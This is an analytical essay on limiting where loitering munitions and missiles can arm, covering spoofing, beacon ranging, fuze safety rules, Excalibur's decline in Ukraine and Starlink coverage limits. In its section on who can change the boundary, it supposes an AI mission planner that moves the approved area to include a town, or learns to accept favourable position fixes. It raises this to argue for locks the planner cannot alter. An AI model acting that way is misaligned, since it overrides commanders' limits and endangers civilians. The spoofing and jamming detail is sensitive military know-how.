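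Image matching has trouble when the ground looks different from the map. Snow hides field boundaries and small roads, and low cloud can hide everything. At night an ordinary camera captures little, and a thermal image may look nothing like a daylight satellite photograph. Open water has no fixed features, and a flood moves the riverbank. Deng and Sentis did not train their system on seasonal changes, which they list as a limitation. Matching building layouts is less affected by changes in light and season, but the buildings must still be visible to the camera.

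Terrain matching works in the dark and through cloud. A radar altimeter measures the aircraft's height above the ground, and the software subtracts this from its height above sea level to get the ground's elevation. After a few kilometres, it can compare the resulting profile of hills and valleys with a stored elevation map. Cruise missiles have used this method for decades. The method needs ground that rises and falls distinctively, so a flat flood plain is close to the worst case.

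An enemy will usually find it harder to falsify several square kilometres of landscape than a radio signal. But the two sources may not be fully independent. If the software uses the satellite position to decide which part of the map to search, a large enough false shift in that position makes it search the wrong part. It may then find no match, or match the wrong field because it looks similar.

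### Measuring the distance to trusted beacons

Radio beacons on the ground can guarantee that a munition is within a certain distance of them, a guarantee that satellite signals cannot give. The munition sends a beacon a random number, the beacon combines it with a secret key and replies, and the munition times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a round trip of 40 microseconds means the signals covered at most 12 kilometres, so the munition is no more than six kilometres from the beacon.

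An enemy without the key cannot answer early, because the random number is unpredictable. They can only block or delay the reply, and a delay makes the munition seem farther away than it is. The measurement therefore sets an upper limit on the true distance, which an enemy cannot falsify. One trusted beacon at the centre of the river rectangle could confine a munition to a circle with a two-kilometre radius, which covers about 12.6 of the rectangle's 24 square kilometres before any allowance for turning.

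This protects a keep-in area but not a keep-out area. If the beacon were in the town and the munition had to stay at least five kilometres away, an enemy could delay the replies to make a munition above the town appear to be more than five kilometres away.

With three beacons that are not in a line, the munition can compute its position, and the enemy cannot fake a position inside the triangle they form by delaying signals. Suppose the munition is at P and the enemy wants it to compute a false position Q inside the triangle. If all three beacons were at least as near to P as to Q, every point in the triangle would be too, including Q itself, which is impossible. At least one beacon must therefore be nearer to Q than to P. The enemy would have to make that beacon seem closer to the munition than it is, but delay can only make it seem farther away.

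The beacons therefore have to surround the area, which is difficult over enemy territory. Suppose the army puts all its beacons on its own side, five kilometres south of the river. If a munition is above the town, four kilometres north of a beacon, a signal takes about 27 microseconds to travel between them and back. A delay of 20 microseconds makes the munition seem three kilometres farther north, inside the approved rectangle, which endangers the town.

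Soldiers or aircraft could place beacons beyond the river, or other drones could carry them. Each beacon would need data on its own position, and its transmissions would help the enemy find it. An enemy who captured a working beacon could also carry it elsewhere, and the area that munitions identified as safe would move with it.

Networks of ground transmitters make much more sense in a country's own territory. Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) describes a June 4, 2026 hearing at which a US House subcommittee discussed, among other subjects, the search for systems to complement GPS. The five witnesses included some from the broadcasting and ground-based navigation industries.

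### Accuracy and integrity

Accuracy is how close a position usually is to the true one, while integrity is how reliably the system warns the user when the position is dangerously wrong. A system can be good at one and bad at the other.

Suppose one navigation system is normally accurate to within 5 metres, but on one flight in 1,000 it is three kilometres off and gives no warning. A second is always about 100 metres off, never more than 300, and correctly reports that limit. The first has an average error of about 8 metres and would rank higher in most comparisons, but over 200 flights it has an 18% chance of at least one large error without a warning. With the second, the army can add 300 metres to the margin and still use about 10.6 square kilometres of the river rectangle.

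A geofence on a weapon mainly needs integrity, meaning that position errors do not go undetected. If the size of an error is known, a wider margin can allow for it, but no practical margin would cover a hidden error of three kilometres. The US Army accepted a similar trade for ordinary navigation when its M-code receiver fell short of the accuracy requirement on the Gray Eagle. It got the requirement changed because, as the programme's manager told Breaking Defense, "we didn't actually need something better."

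Aviation already treats integrity separately from accuracy. A receiver computes how large its position error could be and declares the position unusable if that figure is too large for the manoeuvre. According to Zeng and colleagues, the international civil aviation rules of 2024 added technical criteria for integrity alerts triggered by interference. But the usual calculations assume that faults occur at random, whereas a spoofer chooses the error most likely to escape notice. A failure rate measured in peacetime is therefore of little use for predicting the rate under attack.

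Research on visual navigation mostly reports accuracy, and some scoring methods leave out the errors that matter most for a weapon. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts a position as successful if it is within 25 metres, treats anything beyond 50 metres as drift, and averages the error only over the parts of a flight without drift. This is a reasonable way to compare matching methods, but a geofence depends on the position errors during drift, which the average excludes.

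Deng and Sentis show how a visual positioning system can produce a wrong position that appears reliable. Their elevation map contains only bare ground, so a correctly matched rooftop gets the height of the street below it. Neighbouring rooftops have much the same error, so software that selects matches by majority agreement may accept them. When they used a building map to discard these matches, the share of single images that the system located successfully rose from 88% to 96%. They acknowledge that a large structure missing from the map could still produce a consistent but wrong position. In a war, this could be a new bunker, camouflage net or pontoon bridge.

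The samples are also far too small to demonstrate high integrity. All seven flights in the 254-square-kilometre search succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 35%, at the usual 95% confidence. As with the rocket termination system, showing that a system fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 flights without a failure. Those flights would have to include some at night, in winter and under active interference.

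The public evidence for small, cheap drones consists mostly of average position errors from a few dozen flights over American cities and suburbs. There seem to be no public figures on how often such a drone misjudges its position by a dangerous amount without giving a warning. Armies may have better data, but DOT&E puts even its assessment of the Gray Eagle's M-code receiver in a classified report.

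Higher integrity also means that the munition will more often reject its own position estimate. A system that requires authenticated satellite signals, an independent inertial estimate and a recent match with the ground to agree would be very hard to fool. But over a snow-covered flood plain within range of a jammer, it might have no trusted position for most of a two-hour flight.

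## Tying a weapon's arming to its location

A munition that may lose its trusted position needs a rule for its warhead as well as its flight. The fuze keeps the warhead safe until launch and sets it off at the target. Tying arming to location would add one more condition to those the fuze already checks.

### How a fuze keeps a warhead safe

Until the First World War, most fuzes relied on a single safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent physical signs of launch, according to the US Army briefing *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024). The US military's rules are now in *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017).

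Fuze engineers call such a sign an environment. One example is the violent acceleration inside a gun barrel, which a shell almost never experiences in a warehouse or on a truck. Janow (2012) explained in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, while that revision was in preparation, that a fuze may arm only after it has sensed a sequence of environments during and after launch.

At least two of the safety features must be independent. Janow, who chaired the board that reviews the Army's fuzes, had set out a strict test for independence a year earlier in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*. The failure of one feature must not affect the other. The two must also sense different environments, and velocity and acceleration do not count as different.

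Independence matters for the same reason as with an autopilot and its monitor. If two independent locks each fail once in 1,000 times, they fail together only once in a million. According to Redington, the standard accepts at most that same one-in-a-million chance of accidental arming before launch. The limit rises to one in 10,000 until the munition leaves its tube, and to one in 1,000 from then until it is a safe distance away.

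Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS, shows how the sequence works. In its fuze, the acceleration of firing mechanically releases the first lock, and a change in the shell's spin provides the second sign of launch. A timer keeps the warhead safe until the shell is far enough from the gun crew. Even then, the shell stays unarmed until it receives a separate arm command just before the end of its flight, as Salyers (2008) described in a briefing on the fuze. The shell is therefore unarmed when it passes over people along most of its path.

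### What a location condition would add

Being inside an approved area is not an environment in this sense. A sensor can respond directly to acceleration, but a computer has to work out a position from radio signals, past measurements or a map. Janow listed "good guidance" signals as events rather than environments, and the Army's board prefers safety features that depend on environments.

The board's staff are wary of a fuze relying on another component to confirm even a real environment, such as launch acceleration. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) asked engineers why a proposed arming condition was invalid. In the proposal, the missile's guidance processor confirmed the launch acceleration, and one suggested answer was that the fuze had not sensed the acceleration directly. The same objection would apply more strongly to a position that the guidance processor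 had computed.

A designer can get around much of this by adding location as an extra lock and leaving the existing ones alone:

warhead may arm = first launch sign AND second launch sign AND safe distance AND inside the approved area

A location lock added to the two launch signs can only prevent arming, so if a spoofer defeats it, the munition is no more dangerous than one without the lock. Using location in place of one of the launch signs would be much worse, because a false position could then remove one of the two protections while the munition was still on a truck. But even an added lock can increase the danger if a commander trusts it and approves attacks closer to the town than they otherwise would.

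The lock could also be expensive to certify. Janow warned that a guidance computer becomes safety-critical if it processes sensor data that the fuze relies on, and that certifying such computers is costly and cumbersome. Under the newer rules, any component that designers cannot isolate from the fuze's safety features counts as part of the fuze. For a location lock, that could include the satellite receiver, the inertial sensors, the software that combines their data and the boundary file.

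Redington writes that engineers may simplify the analysis by assuming that a complicated piece of software always fails, provided that the other locks keep the risk acceptable without it. A location lock could pass a safety review on that basis, because the launch locks protect the crew whether or not it works. But the review would not establish whether the location lock protects the town.

The location check should come late in the flight, as Excalibur's arm command does. If the river munition armed on entering its rectangle and then circled for two hours, the wind or a false position could carry it over the town with a live warhead. The check should also use the predicted point of impact. If the munition starts a ten-second dive at a tank 200 metres inside the southern edge, and the tank is driving towards the river at 10 metres per second, the strike will be only 100 metres inside the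 edge. A position error of 150 metres could then put it outside the rectangle, though an error of 50 metres could not.

### Shells that stay inert when they are off target

The US Army already uses a fuze whose arming depends on where the shell is predicted to land. The Precision Guidance Kit, which the Army began sending to Afghanistan in 2013, replaces the ordinary fuze on a 155-millimetre shell and uses satellite positioning to steer the shell with small fins. About five seconds before impact, it predicts where the shell will land. If that point is more than 150 metres from the target, the shell comes down without exploding, according to the Army. The programme's manager told Stars and Stripes that the shell does not arm in that case.

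The kit already ties arming to location, but over a far smaller area. A circle with a radius of 150 metres covers about 0.07 square kilometres, roughly 1/340 of the river rectangle. The crew also sets the circle's centre just before firing, so the commander's information has little time to go out of date.

The Army's accuracy figures suggest how often such a fuze would refuse to arm. They give the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the shells land. If the misses follow a bell curve in each direction, the share that lands more than R from the target is:

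share beyond R = (1/2)^((R/CEP)²)

With the kit, the CEP is under 50 metres, so fewer than one shell in 500 should land more than 150 metres from the target. Without guidance, the CEP at maximum range is 267 metres, and about 80% of shells would miss by more than 150 metres. A kit that stopped steering but could still predict the landing point would therefore turn those shells into duds. If the kit had no position data, the fuze could not make the prediction and would need a default, which the Army's description does not specify.

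In an early Excalibur trial, one of three shells failed to pick up GPS and flew unguided to a fail-safe impact area that the testers had chosen in advance, according to DOT&E's *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectiles*. In tests in Alaska in January 2008, two shells with faulty inertial units flew to what DOT&E calls the ballistic impact point. Army procedure was for the fire direction centre to check the default point before firing and recompute the mission if necessary, according to NDIA's *Excalibur XM982*, a 2007 briefing.

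This precaution makes sense for a shell, because a shell without guidance follows a predictable arc. A loitering munition that loses its guidance does not, so nobody can choose a safe impact point for it before launch. The test shells were probably unarmed when they landed, since the fuze needs a late arm command, but DOT&E's accounts do not confirm this.

### Missiles that would work only in Syria

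During the Syrian civil war, American analysts and officials considered limiting where portable missiles would work. Rebels wanted the missiles for use against government aircraft, but the United States feared that terrorists would get them and shoot down airliners. In October 2012 the defence analyst Anthony Cordesman proposed putting a small GPS chip in each missile to disable it outside the permitted area. In *A Technological Fix for Safely Arming Syria's Rebels* (2012), he also suggested timers, activation codes that the rebels would have to renew, and a device that would disable the missile near civilian aircraft.

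Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, supported the GPS limit. Former officers who had worked with Stingers, the American portable anti-aircraft missile, opposed it. Retired Colonel Vincent Tedesco thought the limit would not be hard to undo, and retired Brigadier General Robert Drolet doubted that engineers could finish it before the Syrian war ended. Michael Pillsbury, also interviewed for *Could New Technology Cut Risk of Giving Syrian Rebels Anti-Aircraft Missiles?* (Chalian, 2012), had asked a Stinger factory in 1985 for batteries that would expire after a few years. The engineers told him that almost anything was possible, but nothing could be done quickly. Some of the roughly 2,300 Stingers that the United States sent to Afghanistan reportedly had such batteries.

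Dillow (2016) reported in *Wanted* that American officials might supply missiles with limits on where or when they work, but that no such missile was publicly known. Portable missiles have little time to check their location. The battery often lasts less than two minutes, and a GPS receiver that starts without recent data typically needs about 30 seconds to download the satellites' orbits. By then the aircraft may have gone. A loitering munition avoids this problem because its receiver runs throughout the flight.

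The Daily Beast's *Can MANPADS Be Controlled in Syria?* (2015) describes another option, borrowed from nuclear weapons. A rebel sends a request code to a distant officer, who checks the situation and sends back a reply that enables the missile, perhaps for a set period. This would let a person decide with current information, but the exchange takes time and an enemy can jam it.

The CIA may have gone further than these proposals. In 2017 WikiLeaks published documents on a CIA project called Protego, which it described as a suspected assassination module for a guided missile. Dutch researcher Jos Wetzels thought that unlikely. In *Harry Potter and the Not-So-Smart Proxy War*, he argued that Protego was a lock that would have restricted portable missiles supplied to proxy forces to a particular time and place. The files seemed to date from 2014 and 2015, and Wetzels could not tell whether anyone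 had built the device, according to *CIA devised way to restrict missiles given to allies*, a 2019 Reuters story in The Business Standard. Outside experts found his analysis plausible. Wetzels called the device "not a watertight solution" and listed weaknesses that insurgents could exploit.

A location error of a kilometre makes little difference for these missiles if the aim is to stop them from working in Europe. Tampering matters far more, because the people with a motive to remove the lock hold the missile for years. Accuracy is more important for the river munition, whose boundary is close to a town. Tampering is less of a concern because the army keeps the munition until launch and it flies for two hours at most.

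Drolet worried mainly about how much damage would follow if the lock failed, and a lock could increase that damage by making governments willing to supply more missiles. In an invented example, a government would supply 100 missiles without locks, or 2,000 with locks that owners can defeat on one missile in ten. The locked shipment would leave 200 missiles that work anywhere, twice as many as the unlocked one. The Daily Beast raised a similar concern, that such controls might lead states to relax their export limits.

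### Refusing to arm or trusting an estimate

The hardest design decision for a loitering munition is what the warhead should do without a satellite position. Suppose an army sends 1,000 munitions to areas like the river rectangle, and when they are ready to attack, 700 have a true position, 250 have none because of jamming, and 50 have a false one because of spoofing.

If the warhead cannot arm without a satellite position, the 250 jammed munitions are useless and the soldiers who needed those strikes will not get them. Letting it arm on an inertial estimate instead would allow some of the 250 to attack, but the army would have to accept the estimate's drift.

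A careful version of the second rule would arm the warhead only if the munition would still be inside the area after allowing for the largest likely position error. The next table uses the accelerometer error from the earlier drift example. It assumes that all 250 munitions lost their signals at the same time and that targets are spread evenly across the six-by-four-kilometre rectangle.

| Minutes since the last trusted position | Possible error | Area where the warhead may arm | Jammed munitions able to attack |
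|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 159 m | 20.9 km² | 218 of 250 |
| 5 | 441 m | 16.0 km² | 166 of 250 |
| 10 | 1,764 m | 1.2 km² | 12 of 250 |

The careful rule therefore lets most of the jammed munitions attack for a few minutes, but almost none after ten. A looser rule would arm the warhead whenever the estimated position was inside the rectangle. All 250 munitions could then attack, but after five minutes one that computed its position as 200 metres inside the southern edge might really be 241 metres outside it.

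A commander could also set different rules for different edges. If the land north of the rectangle is empty and the town lies to the south, the commander could allow more drift near the northern edge. This would recover some of the lost attacks without increasing the danger to the town, if the commander is right about where people are.

Neither rule helps with the 50 spoofed munitions, because their receivers report a position and the enemy decides whether it falls inside the area. An independent check of position would help. If it catches 40 of the 50 but also wrongly rejects 14 of the 700 true positions, the number of munitions disabled under the strict rule rises from 250 to 304, and the number the spoofer controls falls from 50 to 10.

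The enemy would also adapt to the army's choice. If munitions do not arm without a position, the enemy can protect its tanks by jamming and has no need to spoof. If they arm on an inertial estimate, jamming achieves less and the enemy has more reason to spoof. The 250 and the 50 therefore depend partly on the rule, and an army could not measure them once and treat them as fixed.

### What happened to Excalibur in Ukraine

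In a US operational test in February 2010, the Excalibur shells that worked properly missed by a median of three metres, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. The office had warned in 2007 that reliance on GPS might make the shells vulnerable to jamming.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, testified to Congress in March 2024 that about 70% of Excalibur shells fired in Ukraine hit their targets at first, but only 6% did after six weeks, as Russian electronic warfare adapted. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that confidential Ukrainian assessments put the rate below 10% and that Ukraine had stopped using the shells. A fall from 70% to 6% raises the average number of shells needed for each hit from about 1.4 to about 17.

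Crews load secret GPS keys into each Excalibur shell before firing so that it can use encrypted military signals. Jamming is therefore a more likely cause of the shell's loss of accuracy than forged signals. The shell also has an inertial backup, but this evidently did not keep it accurate.

These percentages do not show how many shells had no position. A shell that lands 80 metres off target fails against a single vehicle but could still be well inside a 24-square-kilometre area. How quickly the percentages changed is more useful for thinking about location-bound arming. An army that chose the strict rule when 25% of its munitions were losing their position might regret it six weeks later if that figure had risen to 90%.

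There seems to be no later public hit rate for Excalibur in Ukraine, so it is unclear how much has changed since.

### Destroying a stray drone from outside

A location limit can also be imposed from outside the weapon. In May 2026, after several Ukrainian drones had strayed into the Baltic states, Estonia's defence minister at the time, Hanno Pevkur, suggested built-in kill switches as one remedy. A drone that deviated from its course could then be destroyed "remotely and automatically", he said in Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones*. He had discussed such systems with his Ukrainian counterpart, but did not announce that Ukraine had agreed to install them.

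An automatic self-destruct switch depends on the position the drone calculates for itself, so a spoofed drone may never trigger it. A remote switch can use Estonian radar, which Russian spoofing of the drone's receiver does not affect, but the interference that pushed the drone off course may also block the command to self-destruct.

Designers must decide what a drone does when it loses its link. A drone that destroys itself only on command will keep flying, while one that needs a regular signal to stay in the air will destroy itself. The second design protects Estonia better, but Ukraine would have good reason to refuse it, because a jammer could bring down a whole attack.

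The two countries would also have to agree on who sends the order. Estonia sees the drone on its radar, but Ukraine controls it. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers nine kilometres in three minutes, so a phone call to Kyiv could take too long. Giving Estonia the destruction codes would save time but would let a foreign government stop Ukrainian attacks, and Russia could do the same if it stole the codes.

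Sharing Ukraine's drone routes in advance would help Estonia recognise a stray drone sooner. But Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, called flight paths operational information that Ukraine must decide whether to share, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine proposes expert mission to Baltic states following drone incidents* (2026).

Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, feared that Russia could take control of Ukrainian drones and send them towards civilians. Hourani notes in *Estonia tells Kyiv to tighten drone control after Ukraine offers experts* that Russian drones have also overshot into Romania and Moldova. A remote switch would be most useful against deliberate diversion, if the link survived, and safest to use over the sea or a forest.

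### When a company draws the boundary

SpaceX has limited where some Ukrainian drones can operate without modifying them. It runs Starlink, the satellite internet service Ukrainian forces depend on, and can choose where the service works. A drone that needs Starlink for its video and commands loses both when it leaves that area.

In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian sea drone attack. Isaacson later corrected this. Coverage was already off, and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

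Friendly forces can be on the wrong side of such a boundary. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered coverage cut during Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that Ukrainian troops near Kherson suddenly lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even without such an order, a coverage map that follows the front line will cut off an advancing army unless somebody keeps redrawing it.

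In early 2026, Russian drones were carrying Starlink terminals. SpaceX introduced a speed limit that cut off terminals moving too fast, which Ukrainian accounts put at about 75 kilometres per hour. A speed limit can distinguish an attack drone from a terminal in a trench, but not a Russian drone from a Ukrainian one. Ukraine then drew up a list of approved terminals so that SpaceX could block the rest, including those on Russian drones. Ukrainian users who had not yet registered also lost service.

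Ukraine asked for the 2026 limits, but SpaceX set the earlier ones on its own judgement. A company may have honourable reasons to refuse to support an attack, but it is outside the chain of command, may know little about the battle, and can change its policy suddenly. The White House memorandum of June 2026 aims to stop companies from having such power over AI systems that American forces depend on.

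Cutting the link to its operator may leave a remotely piloted drone unable to find a target, but it does not confine a munition that selects its own targets. That munition can carry on, and the operator would no longer be able to call it back.

### Who can change the boundary

A location lock limits a weapon only if whatever plans the mission cannot alter the lock. Suppose the river munition's AI planner receives the approved area, the position estimate and an instruction to destroy as many vehicles as possible, and most of the vehicles are in the town. If the planner can edit the area, it can move the southern edge two kilometres south to take in the town. The lock will then check the munition's true position against the new boundary and permit the attack, with every component working as designed.

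Giving the planner control over the position estimate would have the same effect, and is easier to do by accident. Navigation software often has to choose which sensors to rely on. If the planner makes that choice, and one doubtful map match places the munition inside the rectangle, the planner could accept that match and discard the other readings. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a planner that succeeds in more missions when it accepts favourable positions could learn to do so in training.

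The planner needs the boundary to avoid wasting time on routes that the lock will block, but a read-only copy is enough. The lock should keep the original, its own position estimate and the rule for comparing them on hardware that the planner cannot modify.

Fuze rules already require much of this arrangement. Janow describes a requirement that the parts controlling arming serve no other purpose. In electronic fuzes, the arming circuit must also be split into at least two parts, none of which can arm the warhead alone. A location lock could follow the same pattern, so that the planner can request arming but cannot grant it. The lock would resemble the independent flight monitor described earlier, but would withhold arming instead of ending the flight.

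Separate hardware still has to receive a new area before each mission, and a digital signature can show that the area came from headquarters. Headquarters computes the signature from the area file with a secret key. The munition carries only the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one, so an enemy who captures the munition can't use that key to sign a false area. The check also fails if anyone changes even one digit of a corner's coordinates.

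The signed file should also contain the start and end times, the munitions it covers and a version number. Otherwise a crew could load yesterday's larger area, which would still have a valid signature. A signature does not show that the area is right, and it gives no protection if the planning software can use the signing key.

Human approval of each change is meant to catch a wrong area, but it can become a formality. An officer who approves 200 files at ten seconds each has probably examined none of them properly. Showing the officer what each change does would help, for example that it moves the southern edge by 900 metres and brings 340 houses inside the area. The army could also require two people to approve an enlargement and only one to approve a reduction.

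Changes during flight are harder. A commander needs to be able to shrink the area if friendly troops cross the river, but any channel for updates gives an enemy or a faulty planner a way to reach the lock. The lock can reduce this danger by keeping only the ground that both areas share:

area after the update = current area ∩ area in the update

If an update moved the whole river rectangle one kilometre south, the munition would keep only the six-by-three-kilometre overlap between the old and new rectangles. Under this rule, no update, genuine or forged, could enlarge the area. A forged update could still shrink it to nothing and disable the munition, so the lock would also need to check signatures in flight.

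### How a weapon should regain permission

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, looks at what happens after a weapon loses permission to attack. He imagines a loitering munition that loses its link and its satellite position inside an approved area and correctly stops short of attacking. If the software restores full permission as soon as the munition receives one clean position, an enemy can influence when it attacks by switching interference on and off.

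Oktenli's rule is that a weapon should lose permissions immediately but regain them slowly. Regaining one should require sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. He doesn't propose one waiting time for every weapon, because a defensive system under heavy attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

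His proposal also requires the army to state in advance separate conditions for navigating, tracking a target, recommending an attack and carrying one out. These might include a reliable position, a geofence and the operator's status. Legal reviewers would see the conditions before the weapon entered service. Each permission would be tied to the evidence behind it and would lapse if the position or the target track changed before the strike.

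One objection is that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that letting the munition keep full permissions under jamming would not defeat the jamming, and would only let it attack on uncertain evidence. He would let it keep the permissions that are still well supported, such as moving, watching or relaying data. It might also still be allowed to attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agreed.

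This works well for a munition that can wait or return, but much less well for one that is running out of power, because spending its last five minutes watching a tank does not stop the tank. A longer wait makes it harder to trick the munition into attacking, but it also makes it easier to stop the munition from attacking at all. If every short burst of jamming restarts the wait, the enemy can prevent an attack without jamming continuously, and Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be harder to locate.

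Oktenli wants testers to record a weapon's permissions throughout an electronic attack, including pulsed interference, and to check whether any return too early. The Pentagon's testing manual for autonomous systems already calls for tests under electronic attack, but Oktenli says it does not make permissions over time a standard measurement. His article is a proposal and reports no tests of its own.

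The scheme works best when the evidence visibly gets worse. If a false position is introduced gradually and consistently, the munition may never lose a permission, so the rule for regaining it would not apply. Requiring independent confirmation before every attack, not only after a visible failure, would cover more of these cases but also cause more refusals.

The signed file should also specify the waiting times and which sources count as independent, alongside the corners of the area. Otherwise, the mission planner could weaken the lock without moving the boundary, either by shortening a wait from 60 seconds to one or by counting two estimates from the same receiver as separate evidence.
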